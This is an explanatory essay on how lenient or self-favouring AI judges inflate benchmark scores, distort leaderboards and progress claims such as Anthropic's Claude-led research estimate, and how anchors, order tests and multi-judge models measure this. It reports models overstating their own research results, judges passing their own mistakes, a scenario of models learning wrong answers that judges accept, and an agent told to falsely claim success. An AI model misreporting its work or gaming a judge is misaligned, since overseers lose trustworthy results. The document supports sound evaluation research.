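*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether AI judges show favouritism even when the criteria are objective. It used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts containing instructions such as "no commas". A program can check whether a response follows each instruction, so the correct verdict is not in doubt. The paper also used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and treated each test of the code as a criterion.

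Twelve models produced responses and judged them. For each judge, the researchers calculated the share of failed criteria that it marked as passed in its own output, then divided this by the same share for unrelated models' output. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows five of the judges, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judge | Ratio on IFEval | Ratio on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
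| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48 to 2.53) | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.30 (0.81 to 1.85) | 5.97 (4.91 to 7.18) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11 to 1.48) | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.07) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00 to 1.06) | 1.54 (1.38 to 1.73) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64 to 1.32) | 1.78 (1.58 to 1.99) |

The paper's headline result is that judges can be more than 50% more likely to pass a criterion that an output failed when the output is their own. The IFEval evidence is weaker than that suggests. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, meaning they were more likely to make this error on their own output, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio of the twelve, with an interval that runs from half as likely to two and a half times as likely.

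The LiveCodeBench results are much clearer, and most judges have ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 20 still needs careful interpretation, because 97% of its verdicts were right and it seldom passed other models' failures. For example, a judge that passes 1% of others' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. GPT-5 also probably failed harder tests than weaker models did. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratios in the table are calculated from all failures, without that control.

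No program can check verdicts on HealthBench, so the researchers compared each judge with the majority verdict of five judges from different families. Self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than the panel did. Self-preference affected criteria that deduct points for a fault more than those that award points. But Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overlook failures in its own responses than in those of unrelated models.

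### Weak judging that looks like self-preference

The finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues showed that judges mark poorly on questions they got wrong themselves, whoever wrote the answer. All of a model's own mistakes are on such questions, so it might pass them simply because it doesn't know the right answer.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a control, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, to separate self-preference from poor judgement. The researchers ask a judge to compare its own wrong or inferior answer with a better one by another model, and record the probability that it votes for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with a different model's wrong or inferior answer and repeat the comparison. If the judge is no more likely to vote for its own bad answer than for the other model's, it has shown poor judgement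 but no self-preference.

For example, Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers to mathematics questions a 31% chance of winning, but it gave other models' wrong answers 36%, so the 31% is not evidence of self-preference.

The researchers repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this control, including *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which had used a panel of outside judges to decide which answers were better. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared. Most of what the earlier studies had counted as self-preference was ordinary error by judges on questions they could not answer.

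The control is fair only if the substituted answers are about as convincing as the judge's own. A strong model's mistakes may be more persuasive than a weak model's, which would leave some false self-preference in the results. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that made the same mistake as the judge, and got consistent though noisier results. For open-ended tasks, other AI models judged which answer was better, so those results are less certain.

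A self-marked score is too high whether the judge favours itself or just misses its own mistakes, but the remedies differ. A judge of similar ability from a different family would remove the self-preference but would still miss mistakes. A reference answer would help the judge spot them, although in the image study, self-residuals were positive even when judges had one.

### Self-preference in stronger models

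Stronger models choose their own answers more often, usually with good reason. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. On mathematics questions where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it preferred its own.

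However, the same model still preferred its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was the wrong one. It preferred its own answer in 55% of all mathematics comparisons, but that figure is not a clean baseline because it includes questions that both models had answered correctly.

The Evaluator Quality Baseline provides a better one. The table gives the average probability that a judge votes for a wrong answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

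| Judge | Its own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | +12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | +17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8% | 39.5% | +7.3 |
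| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

In both families, the larger models favoured their own mistakes more, even after the control. The pattern was less consistent on programming and mathematics, where the largest models made so few mistakes that there was little to measure.

It is also unclear whether longer reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own mistakes less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. But Roytburg and colleagues, who used the control, found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and often made Qwen models favour themselves more.

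A strong model can pass a larger share of its own wrong answers than a weak model does and still gain fewer points, because it has fewer of them. Assuming it passes all its right answers, a model that is right on 95% of questions and passes 86% of its wrong answers raises its score by 4.3 points. One that is right on 40% and passes half of its wrong answers gains 30 points. This may partly explain why the image study, which measured points gained over all answers, found the largest effect in its weakest model, while studies that looked only at wrong answers found larger effects in strong models.

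*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality, rather than on right and wrong answers. Two outside judges, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. A choice counted only if the model made it again with the order of the answers swapped. The study measured self-preference as how often a model chose its own answer, minus how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer when both came from other models.

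Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%, a bias against itself of 23 points.

More capable models were not reliably less biased. On 100 pairs with a large difference in quality, LongCat-Flash-Chat picked the better answer 87% of the time, more than any other model, but it also favoured itself the most. Kimi-Linear-48B did nearly as well at 85% and had a bias of only −4 points. A measured bias near zero does not always mean that a model judges fairly. Llama 3.2 3B had almost no measured bias, but it did no better than chance on the 100 pairs and hardly ever made the same choice when the answers swapped places.

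Some of the measured bias may reflect real differences in quality. The two outside judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. Human experts grouped a deliberately difficult set of answers by quality, and they agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal about 80% of the time.

### Models reporting their own research results

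A model that writes up its own experiments also assesses its own work, even if it gives no formal mark. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. It had to be as good as a recent method by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models overstated their results in their write-ups.

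Epoch AI could detect the overstatement in the write-ups because it had the measured performance of both methods. The test does not show why the models overstated their results. They might describe any research too favourably, or only their own. A comparison like the one in the three-model table, with each model writing up the others' experiments as well as its own, would help show which. The same uncertainty applies when a company's own models rate how much of its research they have done.

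Models may also misjudge their research because they don't know what standard it has to meet. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original researchers gave the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues attributed the poor results partly to the agents' poor judgement of what was good enough to publish. An agent with that weakness could overrate its own paper without favouring itself, and it would probably overrate a similar paper by another model too.

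## What lenient judging does to leaderboards and claims of progress

Leaderboards and claims of progress both depend on differences between scores, so inflation distorts them mainly when it raises some scores more than others. A lenient judge usually raises low scores more than high ones, and testers sometimes change judges between an old model and a new one.

### Gains under one fixed judge

The judge in the running example passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose it grades two successive models, and the old one answers 20% of the questions correctly and the new one 40%. Their reported scores are 43% and 56%, so a gain of 20 points looks like 13.

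The gain shrinks because the judge was already passing 30% of the answers that the new model has corrected. It now passes 95% of them, so each correction adds only 0.65 of an answer to the score. The reported gain equals the true gain multiplied by the judge's discrimination J, as long as the error rates stay the same, so a strict judge with the same J shrinks gains just as much.

The distortion is larger in relative terms. The new model gets twice as many questions right as the old one, but its reported score is only 30% higher. A tester would also need nearly three times as many questions to distinguish the gain from chance with the same confidence.

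This judge also reports 50% for a model that is right on only 31% of the questions, so an announcement that AI has reached the milestone of doing half of some kind of work would come too early. A fixed lenient judge can therefore overstate how capable models are while understating how fast they improve.

### A change of judge between two models

Switching judges can raise a model's score even when the model hasn't improved. A model that answers 20% of the questions correctly scores 23% under a judge that passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, but 43% under the more lenient judge from the running example.

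The table combines the two judges with the two models from the previous example.

| Judge for the old model | Judge for the new model | Old model | New model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true scores) | None (true scores) | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 23% | 41% | +18 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 43% | 56% | +13 |
| Accurate | Lenient | 23% | 56% | +33 |
| Lenient | Accurate | 43% | 41% | −2 |

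The last row shows the risk of upgrading a judge. The new model is twice as good as the old one, but its score is slightly lower because the better judge inflates scores much less. Anyone who compared the published figures would conclude that progress had stopped.

Some changes of judge matter less than this. For example, Artificial Analysis's switch to Luna barely moved its overall index. Testers can't know in advance how much a change will affect scores, so the simplest precaution is to keep the old model's answers and have the new judge rescore them.

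### Putting different judges on one scale

Leaderboard designers can also estimate how lenient each judge is and subtract the difference, as Patel, Rezende and McClain did in *GIM* (2026). GIM has 820 expert-written reasoning problems, most with a rubric. Five fairly cheap AI judges marked the same answers from 53 candidates, nearly all of them a particular model set to a particular reasoning effort.

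The calculation uses *logits*, a scale based on odds. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a score of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. For each candidate, problem and judge, Patel and colleagues fitted the equation

logit of the score = a(A − b) + γ,

plus random noise. A is the candidate's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is how steeply marks on that problem rise with ability. The judge term γ is the judge's leniency compared with the average of the five. Because all five judges marked the same answers, a consistent difference between their marks must come from the judges.

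The most lenient and the harshest judge were 1.10 logits apart, a threefold difference in odds. An answer that the harshest judge marked at 50% would get about 75% from the most lenient one. Average scores differed much less, by at most 8.2 percentage points. The same change in odds raises a mark of 2% only to about 6%, so marks near either end of the scale add little to the gap.

| Judge | Leniency γ (logits) | Average error in ability without the judge term | Average error with it |
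|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.56 | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.49 | +0.32 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

Without the judge term, switching from Haiku to Gemini 3 Flash would raise a candidate's estimated ability by 0.71 logits on average, about a fifth of the full range of abilities. Patel and colleagues describe the 1.10-logit gap as about a third of that range, which overstates its effect on the leaderboard because it compares a difference in marks with a difference in ability.

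A shift of that size is still larger than many real improvements. GPT-5.4 gained 0.62 logits when its reasoning effort went from low to high. If a tester replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the judge with its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and made no correction, every candidate's score would fall by about 0.5 logits, which would hide most of that gain.

With the judge term, a tester can use any one of the five judges and get close to the result of all five together. The estimates differ by 0.10 to 0.16 logits on average, and no candidate moves more than three places.

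Having all five judges mark the same material makes their scores comparable but doesn't make them correct, because the whole panel could still be too lenient. A sixth judge would also need to mark that material before its scores could be placed on the same scale.

Three of the judges took the test themselves, which gives a little more evidence on whether weak judges are lenient. Gemma did best and was the most lenient of the three, while Haiku did worst and was the harshest. This is the opposite of what would be expected if weaker judges were more lenient, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

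### Errors that differ between candidates

Applying the same correction to all of a judge's scores works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every candidate. If they differ, the judge can rank candidates in the wrong order. Suppose candidate A answers 50% of the questions correctly and candidate B answers 45%. The judge passes 95% of the right answers from both, but it passes 10% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's. A then scores 52.5% and B scores about 59%.

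- A's reported score is 0.95 × 50% + 0.10 × 50% = 52.5%.
- B's reported score is 0.95 × 45% + 0.30 × 55% = about 59%.

B, the worse candidate, appears to lead by almost seven points. This could happen if B's wrong answers are nearly right while A's leave out whole sections, or if B and the judge belong to the same model family.

B would overtake A even with a smaller difference in error rates than in this example, because the judge only has to pass more than about 18% of B's wrong answers. If B were right on only 30% of the questions, the judge would have to pass more than 34% of its wrong answers. Such errors are therefore most likely to reorder candidates with similar accuracy.

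GIM's rankings fit this expectation. Patel and colleagues also repeated the calculation separately for each judge. No entry's position varied by more than five places out of 48, and the top eight were especially stable. Claude Opus 4.7 moved the most among the leading models, from 8th with Gemma as judge to 13th with GPT-5.4 Mini or Haiku. The entries it changed places with were all within about 0.2 logits of it. Bias toward a judge's own model family does not explain every move, since GPT-5.4 Mini ranked its own high-effort version 32nd, lower than any other judge did.

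Other changes to the marking, such as splitting bundled criteria in the medical rubrics, have also left rankings mostly intact. A large leaderboard lead probably holds up under a moderately biased judge, but a lead of two or three points may not, even if the benchmark has enough questions to rule out chance.

The two candidates can also be an old and a new version of the same model. Suppose both answer 20% of the questions correctly, but the new version's wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge in the running example passes 45% of them, compared with 30% of the old version's. The model's score rises from 43% to 55%. Using the same judge for both versions doesn't prevent this, because the judge's error rate depends on the answers it grades.

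### Choosing and training by the judge's score

Developers use judges to report scores, and also to select answers and train models. Selection increases the share of answers the judge passes, including answers it passes wrongly.

Suppose a model makes several attempts at each question, and the developer keeps one that the judge passes, or any attempt if none pass. The table assumes that each attempt has a 20% chance of being right and that attempts and verdicts are independent. The reported score is the share of questions for which the kept attempt passed.

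| Attempts per question | Lenient judge: reported | Lenient judge: true | Accurate judge: reported | Accurate judge: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| 4 | 89% | 40% | 65% | 54% |
| 16 | 100% | 44% | 98% | 81% |

Selection raises the true score even with the lenient judge, but only up to 44%, because only 19 of every 43 answers that this judge passes are right. Further attempts produce more passing answers, but those answers are no more likely to be right. Under the accurate judge, 19 of every 23 passing answers are right, so the limit is about 83%. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same question, so both true scores would probably rise less.

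Training on the judge's verdicts could be worse than using them for selection, because training can change which mistakes the model makes. If a model learns to replace a wrong answer with a right one, the chance that the judge in the running example passes it rises from 30% to 95%. If the model instead learns to give a kind of wrong answer that the judge always accepts, the chance rises to 100%. The second change earns slightly more reward and may be easier to learn. Zhou's argument about models trained on their own verdicts involves the same mechanism.

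A benchmark in spatial biology, which studies how cells are arranged in tissue, allows a partial check of what selecting by an AI judge would achieve. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues gave AI agents raw data from tumours and other tissue and asked them to reach a specific scientific conclusion. A program compared each agent's final answer with the accepted one. Four AI judges also scored 792 of the runs against rubrics listing the main steps of the analysis.

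Only 47 of those runs (5.9%) passed the program's check. Rubric scores averaged 72% for runs that passed and 46% for runs that failed. Among the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, 34.2% passed. Selecting only those runs is much better than selecting at random, but about two-thirds of them still have the wrong final answer. In the middle of the range, a higher rubric score did not consistently mean a higher pass rate.

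The correlation between a run's rubric score and whether it passed was 0.24. It was 0.36 when Diks and colleagues compared rubric scores with the share of repeated attempts that passed. Both figures understate how closely rubric scores track passing, because so few runs passed. If rubric scores followed a bell curve and separated passes from failures perfectly, the first correlation would still be only about 0.5. A randomly chosen passing run had a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing run 79% of the time.

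This gap does not show that the judges were lenient, because the rubrics reward partial progress. An agent can complete most of the steps, make a mistake at the end and still deserve a high rubric score. Diks and colleagues rank agents by the program's check and use the rubrics to diagnose failures. They acknowledge that the check can reject a valid conclusion they had not anticipated. They did not select or train agents by rubric score, so their results do not show whether the relationship weakens once agents learn what the rubric rewards.

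The four judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.93, but this agreement is weak evidence that the scores predict whether the final answer is right. Someone reporting the average rubric score could claim that the agents did almost half of the work, even though they reached the accepted conclusion about 6% of the time.

### Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that would let outsiders track how quickly AI is taking over its own development. The judge rated how much of the work AI had done, rather than marking answers as right or wrong.

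*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge then assigned levels on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI leads the work, completing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. In August, 26% of the work was at level 4 and none at level 5. More than 90% was at level 3 (collaboration) or above.

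A separate judge is better than an instance rating its own findings, but the two are not independent. The judge relied on an investigation by Claude, so it could repeat any mistake in that account. A Korean summary of the proposal, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), notes that outside verification would require third parties or other companies' models to check the judge. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor figures like this one, but that verification had not happened when it published the estimate. It is unclear how much people checked the ratings, or whether the same version of Claude rated both months.

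If the rater stayed the same, February's figure limits how much of the August figure could be inflation. A rater that wrongly promoted 2% of the work to level 4 would have produced a February figure of about 2% even if Claude had led none of the work. The actual rater's error rate must therefore have been below about 1%. At that rate, wrong promotions would account for less than one percentage point of August's 26%.

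However, the error rate may have risen as the work changed. By August, roughly two-thirds of the work was at level 3, just below the threshold, where a rater is most likely to make mistakes. If Claude really led 15% of the work and collaborated on another 75%, a rater that promoted about 15% of the collaborative work by one level would report that Claude led 26%. The true share could also be above 26%, because Slack messages and documents may record human discussion more fully than work that agents did alone.

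If a newer Claude rated the August work, some of the rise could come from the change of rater. The change could also have made the rise look smaller, because newer judges are not consistently more lenient or stricter than older ones. Only an extreme difference between the raters would produce the whole increase from under 1% to 26%.

Outside evidence supports a substantial role for AI but can't confirm the figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending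 on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4 times when it included models from other companies.

Those estimates concern how fast the models improved, not the share of work that Claude led. Outsiders also can't fully examine them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

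A more direct test of the 26% figure would have one fixed version of a judge rate the February and August records together, without the dates. Staff or outside evaluators could then rate a sample of the same tasks, focusing on those near the line between collaboration and leadership.

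## Measuring leniency when no stronger judge exists

The surest way to measure a judge's leniency is to compare its verdicts with trusted labels on the same work. For the hardest work, expert labels may be too slow or expensive to collect, and if the candidate is one of the best models available, no better model can check the judge. A tester can still plant answers whose correct mark is known, check whether the judge correctly ranks candidates of known strength, or compare several judges with one another. Of these three methods, only planting answers directly measures how often the judge passes wrong work.

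### Anchor answers

An *anchor answer* is an answer whose correct mark the tester knows in advance. The tester mixes anchors in with the candidate's answers so the judge marks both under the same prompt.

Blank or irrelevant answers are the easiest anchors to make, but they reveal only severe faults in a judge. In the Taiwanese exam study, every blank sheet scored zero, whereas Llama 2 70B passed many trivia answers that said only "Yes". The share of known right answers that a judge passes is an estimate of its sensitivity. To estimate the wrong-pass rate, the tester makes right answers wrong, for example by changing a figure, reversing a conclusion or deleting a necessary condition.

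Suppose a tester plants 200 altered answers and the judge passes 60 of them. The estimated wrong-pass rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. If the candidate's reported score is 56%, solving the earlier formula for the true score gives

θ = (p − (1 − q0)) / (q1 − (1 − q0)) = (0.56 − 0.30) / (q1 − 0.30).

If the tester knows only that the judge passes between 90% and 100% of right answers, the true score is between about 37% (if q1 is 100%) and 43% (if q1 is 90%). Allowing for sampling error in the wrong-pass rate widens the range to about 30% to 48%. So 200 anchors are enough to show that 56% is too high, provided the judge passes the altered answers as often as it passes the candidate's own mistakes.

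The judge may not pass the candidate's real mistakes at the same rate as the artificial faults in the anchors, because artificial faults can be easier to spot. An altered figure often contradicts the rest of the answer, while a candidate that has misunderstood a question usually writes an answer that is wrong but consistent. Anchors also have to come from questions with known answers, which tend to be the easier ones. The judge may also share the candidate's misconceptions, which would make it more likely to pass the candidate's mistakes than errors the tester invented. All of these would make the anchors underestimate the wrong-pass rate, so the true score would be lower than calculated. If the judge passed 40% of the candidate's real mistakes, the true score would be 27% to 32%. The anchors can also overestimate the wrong-pass rate, since one changed figure in an otherwise excellent answer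 may be harder to notice than the many faults of a poor one.

Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) found at Meta that the choice of anchors can change the result completely. Their paper, *Benchmark Factory*, describes an AI agent that builds coding benchmarks from the company's past code changes. A judge, GPT-5.5, compares each candidate's patch (its set of edits) with the one that engineers merged. The researchers gave the judge several kinds of anchor on 142 tasks.

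| Anchor | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The merged patch itself | 100% |
| Only the first half of the merged patch's files | 8% to 28% |
| The patch from a different task | 0% |
| A patch that adds only a comment | 0% |
| Padding of the same size as the real patch | 0% |

The half-finished patches show that the judge sometimes passes bad work, although a few of them may have contained everything that mattered. A tester who used only the last three kinds would conclude that the judge never does.

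The perfect result for merged patches is also misleading, because those patches are identical to the reference. When three engineers reviewed 58 of the judge's verdicts on real work, they rated five as wrong, and all five were rejections. The judge had penalised candidates for leaving out details the task description never mentioned, such as the order of items. Correct answers written independently of the reference would be better anchors for measuring sensitivity.

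A whole candidate can also serve as an anchor. On a 40-task benchmark, Shahidi and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.8 to edit nothing and then claim success. Its pass rate fell from 76% to zero, and the judge, which could read the agent's steps, pointed out the false claim every time. This is encouraging because judges on computer tasks are known to be swayed by confident claims of success, but an agent that has done nothing is the easiest kind to catch.

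A low reported score also sets an upper limit on the wrong-pass rate, as the February figure did for Anthropic's estimate of Claude's research. If a candidate scores 8%, the judge passes at most about 8% of its wrong answers, provided it passes right answers at least as often as wrong ones. This check takes no extra work, but the limit may not hold for another candidate whose mistakes are more convincing.

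### Order tests

An order test checks whether the judge correctly ranks candidates whose relative strength the tester already knows, such as a new model and its predecessor, or one model at high and low reasoning effort. The test needs no labels for individual answers.

Shahidi and colleagues build this test into their system. It accepts a benchmark only if each clearly stronger model beats each weaker one by at least five percentage points and every pass rate is between 10% and 85%. To test whether these rules would detect a bad judge, they broke the judge in five ways and had each version mark the same 52 tasks. Four Claude models had attempted the tasks, one strong, two in the middle and one weak. The researchers did not rank the middle two against each other, which leaves five pairs with a known order.

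| Judge | Strong model | Middle models | Weak model | Pairs ordered correctly by average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working judge | 73% | 65%, 71% | 64% | 5 of 5 |
| Reads only the candidate's account of its work | 96% | 94%, 96% | 90% | 5 of 5 |
| Has no reference patch | 100% | 98%, 100% | 90% | 5 of 5 |
| Passes anything above 10 out of 100 | 100% | 98%, 98% | 98% | 5 of 5 |
| Marks by length alone | 65% | 54%, 58% | 54% | 3 of 5 |
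| Has the reference for a different task | 0% | 0%, 0% | 0% | 0 of 5 |

Leniency that is the same for every candidate does not change their order. The three lenient judges put every pair in the right order. The one that was not given the code gave scores 23 to 29 points above the working judge's, yet it would have passed an order test based on average scores.

Only the limit on pass rates rejected the lenient judges. It catches a judge that passes nearly everything, but it would miss one that reports a 60% pass rate when the true rate is 40%, and it would reject an accurate judge on an easy benchmark. Changing the pass mark can also bring a lenient judge within the limit. The judge that read only the candidates' accounts would have met both rules with a pass mark of exactly 94 out of 100.

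A good judge can also fail an order test on a small sample. On these 52 tasks, the working judge missed the five-point margin for two of the five pairs, because only three tasks separated one pair and only seven separated the other. With about 550 tasks, the benchmarks detected gaps of this size. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high effort and 54.4% at low effort.

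The tester can also be wrong about the expected order. Opus 4.7 did no better at extra-high effort than at high effort, so a test that required an improvement there would have rejected a sound judge. It is therefore safer to compare models that are far apart in capability.

I would use an order test to rule out judges that cannot tell good work from bad, not to measure leniency. On two related benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, acting as judges, ranked the candidates identically, but one scored them about 11.5 points higher than the other. The matching order doesn't show which level of scoring is right.

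### Agreement between judges

When several judges mark the same answers, their pattern of agreement contains some information about their errors. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates without knowing which judgments are correct. It assumes that observers err independently, so if one judge wrongly passes an answer, the others are no more likely to pass it than any other wrong answer.

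With three judges, each answer has eight possible combinations of verdicts. Their frequencies add up to 100%, so seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns, namely the true score θ and each judge's q1 and q0. Each frequency gives one equation. For judges A, B and C, for example, the share of answers that all three pass is

θ·q1A·q1B·q1C + (1 − θ)(1 − q0A)(1 − q0B)(1 − q0C).

The seven equations determine the seven unknowns, provided every judge is better than chance. The method works because independent judges agree more than chance predicts only to the extent that their verdicts track the truth. The covariance of two judges' verdicts, a measure of how much they vary together, is θ(1 − θ)·JA·JB. If A agrees strongly with both B and C, but B and C agree only weakly with each other, A must be the best of the three.

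This reasoning fails when judges share errors, because the method treats all excess agreement as evidence of accuracy. The table shows what three judges might do with 1,000 answers, of which 400 are right. In the first two columns of figures, each judge passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. In the second, all three judges pass the same fifth of the wrong answers, and each independently passes one in eight of the rest. In the last column, all three judges pass every right answer and the same 180 wrong ones.

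| | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 359 | 464 | 580 |
| Two pass | 168 | 74 | 0 |
| One passes | 267 | 141 | 0 |
| None pass | 206 | 322 | 420 |
| True score | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Dawid–Skene estimate | 40% | 52% | 58% |

With independent errors, the method recovers the true score exactly, even though each judge alone reports 56%. With identical errors, it wrongly estimates that all three judges are perfect and that the score is 58%. The judges are unanimous on 57% of answers in the first case, 79% in the second and 100% in the third, so the estimate gets worse as agreement rises. Adding more judges that make the same mistakes would not help.

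### How often judges share errors

Real judges share far more errors than the method assumes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two very different kinds of judge on 5,003 criteria with human labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were ordinary language models. Jev and Perplexity's Decider were "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted verdict.

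The researchers checked whether the language models repeated Jev's most confident errors. On the seven sets of work with graded marks, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected from how often each model gave that answer to other work with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On HealthBench's pass-or-fail criteria, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with 24.8% expected.

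Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Where several people had marked the work, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items they had disagreed about. The shared errors were not mainly lenient. On six of the seven sets, Jev and the language models all gave lower marks on average than the humans did. The study therefore shows that judges with different designs share errors, but it does not show that those errors inflate scores.

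The higher-priced versions of the same three models still repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors. A jury combining the judges did not significantly outperform the best single judge under any condition.

In Peng and colleagues' test of rubric judges on research reports, two leading judges shared on average 16% of their combined errors. That is more overlap than it seems, because if both judges make equally many errors, each repeats about 28% of the other's. The judges were wrong on roughly 8% of items, so if their errors were independent, each would repeat only about 8% of the other's. Some items are harder for every judge, which may be enough to explain the difference, but the errors are still not independent.

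A panel can therefore agree and still be wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that majority votes by panels of 5 to 17 judges were wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. They propose a risk score that combines three signals:

- how evenly the panel's overall preference is divided;
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its confidence departs from what the other judges' verdicts predict;
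- how much the verdicts change when the answers swap places or the rubric's wording changes.

The third signal can expose errors that a vote count would miss. In one comparison of two chatbot answers, every judge chose the answer that humans had rejected, but the verdicts were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. On a set of academic questions, the panel was wrong on 23% of all items but on only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The score can help people choose which verdicts to review, but it does not estimate the panel's leniency, and it may miss errors that all the judges make confidently and consistently.

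### Modelling the shared errors

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) drops the independence assumption. Its Ising model gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly they tend to vote together beyond what the truth explains. In the most flexible version, these numbers differ between right and wrong answers, so the model can account for judges that all miss the same kind of mistake.

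They tested the model with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and did not use the correct labels to fit it.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Most flexible Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Those gains are substantial, but the model needs many judges. With three, it has 13 unknowns and only seven observable frequencies. With six, it has 43 unknowns and 63 frequencies, which may be enough if the judges' errors differ sufficiently. If their errors are identical, the Ising model cannot recover the truth either. For example, 580 unanimous passes and 420 unanimous fails fit accurate judges with a true score of 58% and lenient judges with a true score of 40% equally well. The inaccurate summaries in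 the third task were also artificial, so the result may not carry over to natural mistakes.

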